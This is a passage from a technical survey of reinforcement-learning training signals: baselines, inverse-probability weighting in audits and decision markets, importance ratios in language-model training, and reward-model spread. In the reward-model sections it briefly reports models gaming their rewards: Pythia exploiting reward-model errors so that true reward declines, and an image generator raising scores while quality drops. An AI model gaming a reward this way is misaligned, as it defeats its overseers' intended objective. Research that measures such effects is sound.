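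The reported experiments favour hints. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, accuracy was 27.3% without hints, 33.8% with a fixed weight of one half, and 36.7% with the weight set by the paper's formula. These results deserve caution, because another table compares what each method needed to reach 50% accuracy on the same test, and none of them reached it.

If hints do help, it is probably for a reason the bound leaves out. A model that never solves a problem gets no gradient from it, no matter how many answers it samples without hints. A hint that leads to some right answers gives the model a gradient, which may be better than none even if it is biased.

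### Equal variance, different results

How well the policy learns depends on more than the baseline's effect on variance. In the two-action example, baselines of 99.5 and 101.5 are equally far from the best one.

| Baseline | Gradient if first action sampled | Gradient if second action sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 101.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Both have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. But both rewards are above the lower baseline, so whichever action the policy samples becomes more likely, while the higher baseline makes the sampled action less likely. The lower baseline can therefore lock the policy into an action it happened to sample early, because the policy keeps sampling the action it has just reinforced.

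In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with three actions that earn rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. The policy started with only a 0.6% probability of choosing the best action, and they ran it 15 times with each baseline. When the baseline was 0.5 above the one with minimum variance, every run ended at the best action. When it was 0.5 below, the variance was the same as at 0.5 above, but some runs settled on the second-best action. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best action.

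They then proved that, in one case, the minimum-variance baseline leads to the wrong action with positive probability while a noisier baseline always succeeds. The minimum-variance baseline can lie below the second-best reward, and sampling the second-best action then reinforces that action. Any baseline between the best and second-best rewards makes the best action more likely at every step, whichever action the policy samples. A designer rarely knows where that interval lies, but the value function tends to be safer than the minimum-variance baseline. If the policy in the two-action example chooses the better action 90% of the time, the value is 100.9 and the minimum-variance baseline is 100.1.

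Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. When the baseline was set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. It earned more with higher baselines, though its policy did not fully converge to the best one. Their proofs of this pattern cover only one-step problems with natural policy gradient. For ordinary policy gradient with two actions, they proved that the policy eventually reaches the best action, but in practice it could stay stuck for a long time.

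*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that natural policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 if the baseline is the true value function and the steps are small enough. The baseline works by making updates less aggressive, which keeps the probability of the best action from vanishing. Lower variance cannot explain the result, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline.

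When the learner sees the exact expected reward of each action it samples, no update makes the policy worse, and the step size can stay constant. With noisy rewards, an unlucky result can make a good action less likely to be chosen. The proof then needs smaller steps when the sampled action is less probable or its expected reward is closer to the policy's average, so learning slows down most when actions are hard to tell apart.

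There is less evidence from language models. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hölder Policy Optimisation*, vary a parameter p that controls how much an update concentrates on a few tokens. A higher p loosens their upper bound on the gradient's variance. Accuracy was best at p = −1 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but at p = 3 on the harder AIME 2024. They suggest that hard problems depend on a few important tokens whose signal a low p dilutes. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 46.7% at p = 3 is just one problem more than the previous best of 43.3%.

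## Rewards divided by a small probability

Some rewards depend on outcomes that the designer sees only part of the time. A teacher may check only a few of the essays that students have graded, and a company that picks one of two plans never learns how the other would have turned out. *Inverse-probability weighting* keeps the reward right on average. If a behaviour should earn a reward of S and the designer observes it with probability q, the designer gives a reward of S/q after observing it and nothing otherwise. The average reward is q × S/q = S.

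Dividing a reward S by q, the probability that the designer sees the result, multiplies the second moment by 1/q, because the average squared reward becomes q × S²/q² = S²/q. For example, a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. If q is 0.05, a success earns 20 when the designer sees it and 0 otherwise. The second moment rises from 0.5 to 10, and the variance rises from 0.25 to 10 − 0.25 = 9.75.

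Only about half of this variance comes from having fewer observations. If μ is the mean of S, the variance of the payment is

Var(S)/q + μ²(1 − q)/q,

which is 5 + 4.75 in the example. The 4.75 comes from the chance of receiving nothing for good work, and a baseline removes it without adding bias. The designer pays a fixed amount b for every task and adds (S − b)/q for the tasks that they check. The average is still S, and with b = 0.5 the variance is 5.

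The table compares two workers who succeed on 50% and 60% of separate tasks. It shows how many tasks each worker must do before the better worker's expected lead in pay reaches two standard deviations.

| Payment | Tasks per worker | Checks per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Every task checked | 196 | 196 |
| 5% checked, no baseline | about 8,560 | about 430 |
| 5% checked, baseline of 0.55 | about 3,960 | about 200 |

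With the baseline, each check is as informative as it would be if the designer checked everything. But a checked failure now costs the worker 10.45, and many designers can't fine people that much.

If q is the same for every behaviour, dividing by q only changes the scale of the rewards. The division matters when q differs between behaviours, or when the reward has to outweigh something fixed, such as the worker's effort.

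### Random audits

Suppose a worker saves $2 by skipping a safety check. If an employer audits 5% of jobs, the fine has to exceed $2/0.05 = $40 to make skipping unprofitable on average. A limit on the fine therefore sets a minimum audit rate. If the fine can't exceed $20, the employer has to audit more than 10% of jobs.

An employer who can't impose fines can still remove the noise that a baseline would remove by auditing a fixed number of tasks. In the 0-or-1 example, auditing each of 100 tasks with 5% probability gives total pay a variance of 975. Auditing exactly five, chosen at random, reduces it to 500. The employer should choose the five after the worker has finished, because a worker who has already had five audits knows that nobody will check the rest.

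Auditing the most valuable work more often also reduces noise without adding bias, as long as the employer divides each payment by the probability of auditing that task. If one task is worth $10 and another $1, auditing each with probability 10% gives second moments that add up to 1,010. Making the probabilities proportional to value, at 18.2% and 1.8%, reduces the sum to 605 with the same expected number of audits.

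### Forecasts that guide a decision

Decision markets use forecasts about several possible actions to choose one of them. The economist Robin Hanson proposed running a separate prediction market for each action, where traders forecast what would happen if the decision maker took it. The decision maker compares the final forecasts and chooses an action, and the markets for the other actions are void. In the version studied below, a trader who changes a forecast earns the resulting change in its score under a proper scoring rule.

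In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets say 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, and so can profit only by correcting the forecast for A. If the trader reports both beliefs honestly, the manager hires B, the market for A is void and the trader earns nothing. If the trader raises the forecast for A to 70% and also pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A. The trader then profits from the correction, and nobody scores the false forecast for B.

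Their fix gives every action a nonzero probability and divides the payment by the probability of the action taken. The table shows the trader's expected pay under the Brier rule. The dishonest trader reports 70% for A and 65% for B, and "95/5" means the manager has a 95% chance of hiring the developer who looks better.

| Decision and payment | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the apparent best | 0 | 0.0100 |
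| 95/5, undivided | 0.0005 | 0.0084 |
| 95/5, divided by the probability | 0.0100 | −0.0125 |

If the manager only randomizes, the trader still gains by making the manager likely to hire A. Dividing the payment by the probability of the decision made cancels the probabilities out of the expected payment, so the trader has nothing to gain from influencing the decision. Traders don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero.

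Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best if some action has no chance of being taken. If two traders disagree only about that action, any given report earns both of them the same expected payment, so the rule can't give each a strict reason to report their own belief. The positive result covers only a trader who considers one forecast at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly may still gain by misleading other traders first and correcting the price later.

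### What the repair costs

The honest trader in the example earns nothing 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the manager hires A, and the trader gains 1.4 if A finishes on time or loses 2.6 if not. The standard deviation of the trader's reward is 0.41, compared with 0.09 if the manager were certain to hire A. Telling this trader apart from one who leaves the forecast at 60% therefore takes about 6,800 such decisions instead of 336.

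Traders must also be able to cover their losses. If they deposit their maximum loss for a year at 5% interest, the deposit costs 0.0065 when A is certain to be hired, which is less than the expected gain of 0.01. When A has a 5% chance of being hired, the deposit costs 0.13, which is 13 times the expected gain. Traders may therefore leave small errors in the forecasts for unlikely actions uncorrected, even though the incentive is right on average.

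Chen and colleagues find the smallest probability that a fixed budget allows for an action by dividing the most that traders could earn from it, before weighting, by the budget. Suppose a Brier point is worth $1,000 and both markets opened at 50%. With closing forecasts of 70% for A and 80% for B, traders could earn up to $160 on A and $210 on B. A budget of $3,200 then requires probabilities of at least 5% for A and 6.6% for B, and the manager assigns the remaining probability to B. Hiring A 5% of the time lowers the chance of finishing on time by half a percentage point. Halving that probability would recover a quarter of a percentage point but double the required budget.

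The harder problem is that the manager has to follow the draw. When it selects A, everyone can see that B is better, and Chen and colleagues concede that hiring A anyway is "simply not credible behavior". The debate continues over *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a reply to critics, offers prices conditional on random decisions as one solution, while *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls market-made decisions a hard problem in general.

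It is also unclear how often real traders manipulate. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports an online experiment in which participants traded on two urns, each holding 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. The decision maker wanted to draw a black ball, and traders knew the contents of both urns. Nearly half of the candidates had been excluded for failing a test on the rules. There was some manipulation when a trader was alone and prices determined the choice, but none when there was a second trader. Giving both urns a chance of being chosen led to more wrong choices than always picking the urn with the higher price.

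*An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) found in a laboratory that whether the incentive was correct did affect how well prices combined traders' information. The results may differ because ElKashef gave participants separate pieces of information that the market had to combine, whereas any trader in the online experiment could have set both prices correctly alone. The online result is a good reason to doubt that randomizing is worthwhile in simple settings with small stakes, but it is weaker evidence about markets in which information is scattered.

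### Moving the risk to someone else

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, replace scores with shares. A share pays 1/q if the decision maker takes the action, which has probability q, and the forecast outcome follows. Otherwise it pays nothing, and traders get no refund if the decision maker takes another action. Expected profits are the same as with scores, but a trader who only buys shares can't lose more than the shares cost.

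In one of their examples, both markets open at 50% and use the logarithmic rule. A trader raises the forecast of success to 88% for one action and lowers it to 27% for the other. The table shows the largest possible losses if the first action has a 5% chance of being taken.

| Design | Trader's largest loss | Market creator's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Shares | 2.1 | 37.9 |

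The market creator takes on the risk the trader sheds. Since traders can buy any number of shares, the creator can't know the largest possible loss in advance. Wang and Pfeiffer show that buying shares amounts to making the scored bet and buying a lottery ticket with an average profit of zero. They suggest outside insurers could take the other side of the lottery. This would move the risk to people better able to bear it, but the trader's scored bet would be as noisy as before.

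### Accepting some dishonesty or using another signal

Some designs accept a small incentive error to keep payments down. In *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024), people forecast each project's effect on outsiders and then vote on which project to choose. Every project has a positive probability of being chosen, and dividing the forecast reward by that probability stops people from voting for whichever project would pay off their forecasts. They may still skew their forecasts because they care which project wins.

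The size of this distortion depends on how large the payments are relative to the forecaster's stake in the decision. If a Brier payment is scaled by B, misreporting by e costs the forecaster Be² on average. If the misreport also earns the forecaster ke by influencing the decision, the most profitable misreport is k/(2B), so halving the payments doubles it. Monroe and Waggoner prove that their mechanism still achieves nearly the best possible total welfare when each person's stake is small. With two projects, their bound on the shortfall falls to a quarter of its previous value when total welfare grows 32-fold relative to the largest individual stake.

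A designer can also concentrate the payments where a false forecast would do the most harm. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall, with advice from a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Misreporting matters most near the probability of rain at which the mayor would switch venues, so the penalty for it should be steepest there. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) applies a similar idea to many advisers paid from a fixed budget. For one family of decision rules, its mechanism limits manipulation to within logarithmic factors of the best guarantee possible.

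Another way to avoid rare payments is to score forecasts against something the decision maker always observes. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) have traders forecast the decision maker's private signal about an action. This signal is correlated with whether the action would succeed. The score no longer depends on the decision, so the decision maker can always take the best action. In simulations, agents that learned under this mechanism performed about as well as a statistical model with access to all their information.

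The signal in those simulations was right two thirds of the time, so J, the measure used earlier for faulty answer keys, is only 1/3. Even so, separating forecasts of 70% and 60% takes about 3,500 questions when payment is based on the signal, compared with 6,800 when it is based on the real outcome and the manager takes the action 5% of the time. Paying on the real outcome is better only if the action's probability exceeds about 10%. However, paying on the signal requires that traders not share its errors and that they trust the decision maker to report it honestly.

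A decision maker with a single adviser may not need forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder, 2014) analyses asking one expert to recommend an action, which works if the expert's interests match the decision maker's. Giving the expert a share of the profit from the chosen action aligns their interests without randomizing, but how to extend this to several advisers who disagree is an open question.

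### Learning from another policy's outputs

Training methods for language models often use outputs from a different policy, such as the same model a few updates earlier. If the old policy μ produces output y with probability μ(y) and the new policy π with probability π(y), weighting each reward by π(y)/μ(y) gives the right average, because

Σ μ(y) × [π(y)/μ(y)] × R(y) = Σ π(y)R(y).

If the new policy would produce an output 10% of the time and the old policy produced it 1% of the time, that output has a weight of 10.

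The weight of a language model's output is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the old policy chose between two tokens with equal probability at every position, and the new policy prefers one of them by 52.5% to 47.5%. Each ratio is then 1.05 or 0.95. The average weight is 1 at any length, but the weights spread out quickly as the output gets longer.

| Tokens | Median weight | Average squared weight |
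|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | about 1,790 |

At 3,000 tokens, about 0.3% of outputs account for half the total weight. A batch of a few hundred outputs may contain none of them, and a batch that contains one gets most of its update from that output.

Training methods limit this noise in three ways, each of which biases the gradient estimate even if the reward is correct. Clipping sets a maximum for the weight, so outputs that the new policy makes much more likely count too little. Truncation multiplies only some of the ratios. For example, when PPO and GRPO update a token, they use only that token's ratio and ignore how the new policy changes the probability of the tokens that follow. Dropping the ratio gives every output a weight of 1, which removes all the noise from the weights but treats the old policy's outputs as if the new policy had produced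 them.

*Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the source of the earlier toy example, also tests truncation on language models. To update a token, its method multiplies that token's ratio by the ratios of the next N − 1 tokens. Setting N = 1 is the usual practice, and using all later tokens gives the exact objective. The paper proves that the upper bound on the bias shrinks as N grows, while the upper bound on the sampling error can grow exponentially.

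The experiments drew eight answers to each of 128 problems and split them across four updates, so the policy had already changed by the later updates. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent. DPPO is the N = 1 version with the same rule for excluding tokens whose probabilities have changed too much.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.2 | 25.4 |
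| GRPO | 26.4 | 46.1 |
| DPPO | 27.9 | 50.1 |
| Multi-step correction | 30.7 | 51.5 |

N = 4 worked best, and every larger N that the paper tested also beat N = 1. A reduction in bias probably doesn't explain the gain, because going from N = 1 to N = 4 lowers the paper's upper bound on the bias by only 0.6% for a 1,000-token answer. The method also clips the product of the later ratios, by default to between 0.8 and 1.2, so it leaves out most of the exact correction.

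Smoothing is a more likely explanation, which the paper also offers. Neighbouring tokens share most of their later ratios, so their weights move together. The proportion of neighbouring pairs with one weight above 1 and the other below fell from 20% to 10%.

### Dropping the ratio altogether

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model answer a question, read a larger model's critique and answer again. They trained the model on its second answers to improve its first answers, which it writes without a critique. Because the model wrote the second answers after reading the critique, an unbiased update has to weight each one by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique.

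They compared this with clipped weights and with no weights, on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Weighting made training unstable even with clipping, while dropping the weights gave the most stable training and the best final accuracy. They conclude that mild bias is "benign relative to the variance" that the weights add. The training curves for this comparison show two clipped versions that weight each token separately, so the curves are better evidence against clipped ratios than against the full product.

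On the Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, the complete method reached 80.2% and GRPO without critiques reached 37.3%. On MATH500, they reached 54.8% and 52.6%. These gains combine the effects of adding critiques and dropping the weights, so they don't measure how much the bias helped.

Lower noise may not be the only reason that dropping the weights worked. An unbiased update has the same average as ordinary training without critiques. If the model gives a certain right answer 1% of the time unaided and 50% of the time after a critique, the correct weight is 0.02, which cancels the increase in frequency. Without the weight, the model learns in full from the answer each time it appears. The bias pulls the model towards answers that are better than its own, much as hints from an expert's solution do. Dropping the weights is riskier when the answers come from a policy worse than the one being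 trained.

### When a cap does harm

A cap on weighted rewards is harmless if it reduces all of them by the same factor, because it then changes only their scale. For example, suppose an employer audits every kind of task equally often. A cap that lowers the pay for a success from 20 to 10 then halves the reward for every kind of task.

A cap that mainly lowers the weights of rare actions undervalues those actions. Suppose an old policy chose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and each choice earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A succeeds 50% of the time and B 60%. Dividing 1 by the probability of choosing each action gives A a weight of 1.11 and B a weight of 10.

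| Cap on the weight | Average for A | Average for B | Standard deviation for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

A cap of 9 reduces B's noise by 10% but shrinks its lead over A by 60%. Any cap below 8.3 puts A ahead, and more data then makes the wrong choice more certain. But if B succeeded 40% of the time, a cap of 5 would triple A's lead and halve B's noise. Capping favours the actions the old policy chose most often, which helps if those actions are the best ones and hurts if a rarer one is better.

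PPO's clipping has a similar bias, but its effect is less permanent. With a limit of 1.2, a token stops receiving updates that raise its probability once that probability is 20% above its old value. A token that started at 50% can therefore get to about 60%, while one that started at 1% gets only to about 1.2%. But the next batch is sampled from the updated policy, and the limit is then relative to the new probability. At 20% per batch, a token needs about 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50%, if the model samples it often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

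## Reward models that rank correctly but barely separate answers

Too little spread in rewards is the opposite problem from too much noise. An examiner who marks every essay between 60.0 and 60.1 may rank them all correctly, but a student who turns a poor essay into an excellent one gains at most a tenth of a mark.

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then use a policy gradient method to train a language model to produce answers that score highly. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the language model can still improve very slowly when the reward model is accurate.

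### How a small spread slows training

For a given prompt, the reward spread is

Σ π(y)(r(y) − V)²,

where π(y) is the probability that the model produces answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward and V is the average reward. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while spread depends on the distances between them. Dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves accuracy unchanged and divides the spread by a million. Spread also depends on the model in training, because answers that it almost never produces hardly count.

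In the simplest setting, where each answer has its own logit, that logit rises at the rate π(y)(r(y) − V). In the earlier two-action example, with rewards of 101 and 100, the rate was 0.25 for the better action. With rewards of 100.001 and 100, it would be 0.00025. Both pairs of rewards rank the actions correctly, but the second trains the model a thousand times more slowly.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models. If S is the average spread over the training prompts at the start of training, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

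C / ∛S.

The bound therefore scales as the spread to the power −1/3. It applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. The first step of the proof is that an answer affects the gradient only if it is reasonably probable and its reward differs from the average. If the spread is small, few answers meet both conditions, so the gradient is small too. The second step shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly and training is slow.

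They then prove that accuracy cannot make up for a lack of spread. For any starting model, they construct two reward models:

- The first puts every answer in the right order but gives all of them rewards between 0 and 1/T. Training time grows at least in proportion to T, which can be as large as one likes.
- The second gives a reward of 1 to one good answer and rewards close to 0 to all the others, which it puts in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Training time is at most on the order of 1 divided by the starting probability of the good answer.

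A similar construction shows that the best reward model depends on the model being trained. One that rewards only a single good answer works well for a model that often produces that answer, but for a model that almost never does, the spread in rewards is close to zero.

The bound gives only a loose minimum for training time. Its constant C contains 1/(8L²), where L is the maximum length of an answer, so allowing answers of up to 512 tokens reduces the bound by a factor of about two million. In the two-action example, when the spread falls by a factor of a million, the bound rises a hundredfold but training slows a thousandfold. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) nevertheless treats the cube root as a law for how long training takes, and uses it to justify sampling more answers to prompts with a large spread. The theorem in *MMR1* (2025), which selects prompts in a similar way, is better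 suited to this purpose because it guarantees that the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's spread.

### The experiment with Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They treated the scores of a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five reward models on its preferences. The training pairs were Pythia's own answers for some prompts and UltraFeedback's answers for the rest. They also made a sixth reward that was perfectly accurate but had a low spread, by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

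In the table, on-policy accuracy is accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and off-policy accuracy is accuracy on UltraFeedback's.

| Reward | Spread | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
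| Accurate, low spread | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They scaled each reward so that its total variance over all prompts and answers was 1, so the spread is roughly the share of the variation between answers to the same prompt. For the true reward, this is only about a quarter. The rest is variation between prompts, and the model learns nothing from it because the baseline removes it.

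The low-spread reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on some of the trained reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes declined, as Pythia learned to exploit their errors.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with spread, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and 0.94 with an average of spread and accuracy. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only six rewards. Among the five trained models, spread and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. The contrast between 0.83 and −0.28 depends on the sixth reward, which Razin and colleagues designed to separate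 spread from accuracy.

The correlation with spread was also much weaker when they repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Pythia-1B.

| Experiment | Spread | On-policy accuracy | Spread and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
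| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Spread predicted the gain in the reward used for training much better, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This is expected, because a large spread helps a model learn whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not it is correct.

Tests with four public reward models support the same conclusion. When Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with GRPO, the reward model with the largest spread, 0.55, raised its own score the most but true reward by only 0.080. The one with the smallest spread, 0.41, raised true reward the most, by 0.131. The best reward model also depended on the starting model. With RLOO, the reward model that worked best for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B was among the worst for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

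### What rescaling can repair

The theory assumes exact gradients, as if the learner could average over every possible answer, so noise plays no part in the slowdown. If there is also no penalty for moving away from the starting model, multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes training exactly 1,000 times faster, so a uniformly small spread would be easy to fix.

In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all rewards by a constant did not change their results. One likely reason is that their optimizer, Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. They also warn that when rewards are close together, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from samples, and that rescaling amplifies this noise. Because rescaling doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio, larger rewards help only if the steps were too small.

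Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, can fix more. Pythia learned slowly from the sixth reward because RLOO does not do this division, so the factor of 0.001 left half of the prompts contributing almost nothing. Dividing would cancel that factor, and the reward would then train Pythia almost exactly as the true reward does.

But this division also gives more influence to prompts on which the scores are mostly noise. Suppose half of a model's answers to each of two prompts are good, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. Good answers score 1 higher on average than bad ones on the first prompt, but only 0.02 higher on the second. The noise variance is the same on both prompts before the division, but afterwards it is 0.04 on the first and 0.99 on the second, about 26 times as much.

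*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows that two popular reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give nearly equal scores to different images made from the same prompt. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these scores magnifies differences that have little to do with quality. The image generator then learns to raise its score by tiny amounts while its images get worse.

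Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, reshape the rewards instead of rescaling them. For each group of answers, they maximize the variance of the rewards while preserving their average and order and staying within the permitted range. The adjusted rewards take at most three values: the maximum, the minimum and one in between. For example, four equally likely answers with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 receive 1, 1, 0 and 0. This raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.25. No pair is reversed, but the first two answers now tie, and so do the last two.

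Yang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary GRPO on a Pythia model, using two reward models and four runs of each method. Their method reached a higher true reward after the same number of steps. The larger spread cannot explain the gain directly, because GRPO divides the rewards by their spread. In the example, the four answers have weights of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 before the change and 1, 1, −1 and −1 after it. The update then depends less on the extreme scores and more on the middle ones, which may explain the gain.

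### Selecting the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without training the language model. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best of the N answers, however close the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that no other reward model can do better. But if two scores differ by 0.001 and each has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the choice between them is practically random.

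The evidence on reward model benchmarks fits this difference between selection and training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted results in best-of-N selection. In RLHF, results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. Training with one kept improving the language model, but training with the other made its performance collapse. The paper did not measure spread, and it attributes the collapse to the language model exploiting the reward model's errors.

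### Dropping prompts with equal rewards

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward variance on a prompt is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. In a small sample of answers, the variance is often exactly zero because the model gets them all right or all wrong. For a group of G answers, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

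| Success rate | Equal rewards, 8 answers | Equal rewards, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

These groups become more common as the model masters its training problems. *DAPO* (2025) discards them and draws new prompts until the batch is full, a procedure called dynamic sampling. Its experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, with 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Four other changes raised this to 42%, and then adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. These results don't show what dynamic sampling would do alone.

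Dynamic sampling keeps the size and reliability of updates steady as more prompts become too easy, but it does not extract more information from each generated answer. If half the groups contain answers that all get the same reward, the method has to generate about 1,024 groups to fill a batch of 512. An unfiltered batch of 1,024 would contain the same 512 useful groups and so have the same signal-to-noise ratio. *DAPO* argues that generating the extra groups need not add much time, because a few very long answers usually determine how long each batch takes.

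Other papers consider the extra sampling a more serious problem. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that finding at least one right and one wrong answer to a prompt takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average. That is 3 attempts at a success rate of 50% and about 100 at 1% or 99%. This calculation assumes that the learner keeps trying the same prompt, whereas *DAPO* moves on to another. Even so, at a success rate of 99%, *DAPO* must generate nearly seven groups of 16 answers for each one it keeps. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* also points out that published training curves usually count updates and leave out the discarded answers, so they understate how much computation dynamic sampling takes.

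The results elsewhere are mixed:

- *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) includes filtering of equal-reward groups in its recommended recipe for large training runs.
- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling raised the cost of each step without reliably improving accuracy. It suggests that the method removes good answers and leaves poor ones to compare with each other, but *DAPO* discards whole groups, not single answers.
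- *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, considers discarded answers too expensive. Sampling more answers per prompt cut the rate of equal-reward groups by 17%.
- *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that filtering reduced instability on hard problems but did not eliminate it.

Filtering also changes the effect of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems that it had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The reward provided no signal on these problems, so the penalty dominated the updates. Unless a designer filters such prompts out, the penalty pulls the model back toward its starting point.

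Filtering out groups with equal rewards is less useful when scores are continuous, because two answers rarely get exactly the same score. A group with a tiny spread passes the filter, and GRPO gives it full weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation. For continuous scores, *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts the prompts so that the model's answers differ more in quality.

Errors in the reward can also create spread between answers that are equally wrong. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem, but the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong answers at random. With eight answers per group, 57% of groups contain both accepted and rejected answers. Dynamic sampling keeps these groups, even though the differences between their rewards are only noise. Methods that give more samples to prompts with a large observed spread have the same weakness.

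### Partial credit and mediocre answers

*What Broke & Why* recommends filtering out groups whose answers all get the same reward, or using a reward with more than two values. Partial credit, for example, can separate answers that would all have counted as wrong. But Shang and colleagues show that a larger spread in rewards at the start can lead to slower training later.

In one of their examples, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of giving the best answer and a 20% chance of giving the mediocre one. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's logit rises about 17 times as fast as the best answer's. The model soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, so the spread falls almost to zero and the model is slow to learn the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if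 the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the reward is biased so that the mediocre answer also earns −1, only the best answer has an above-average reward, and the model moves straight towards it. The biased reward therefore trains the model faster than the correct one, even though neither has any noise.

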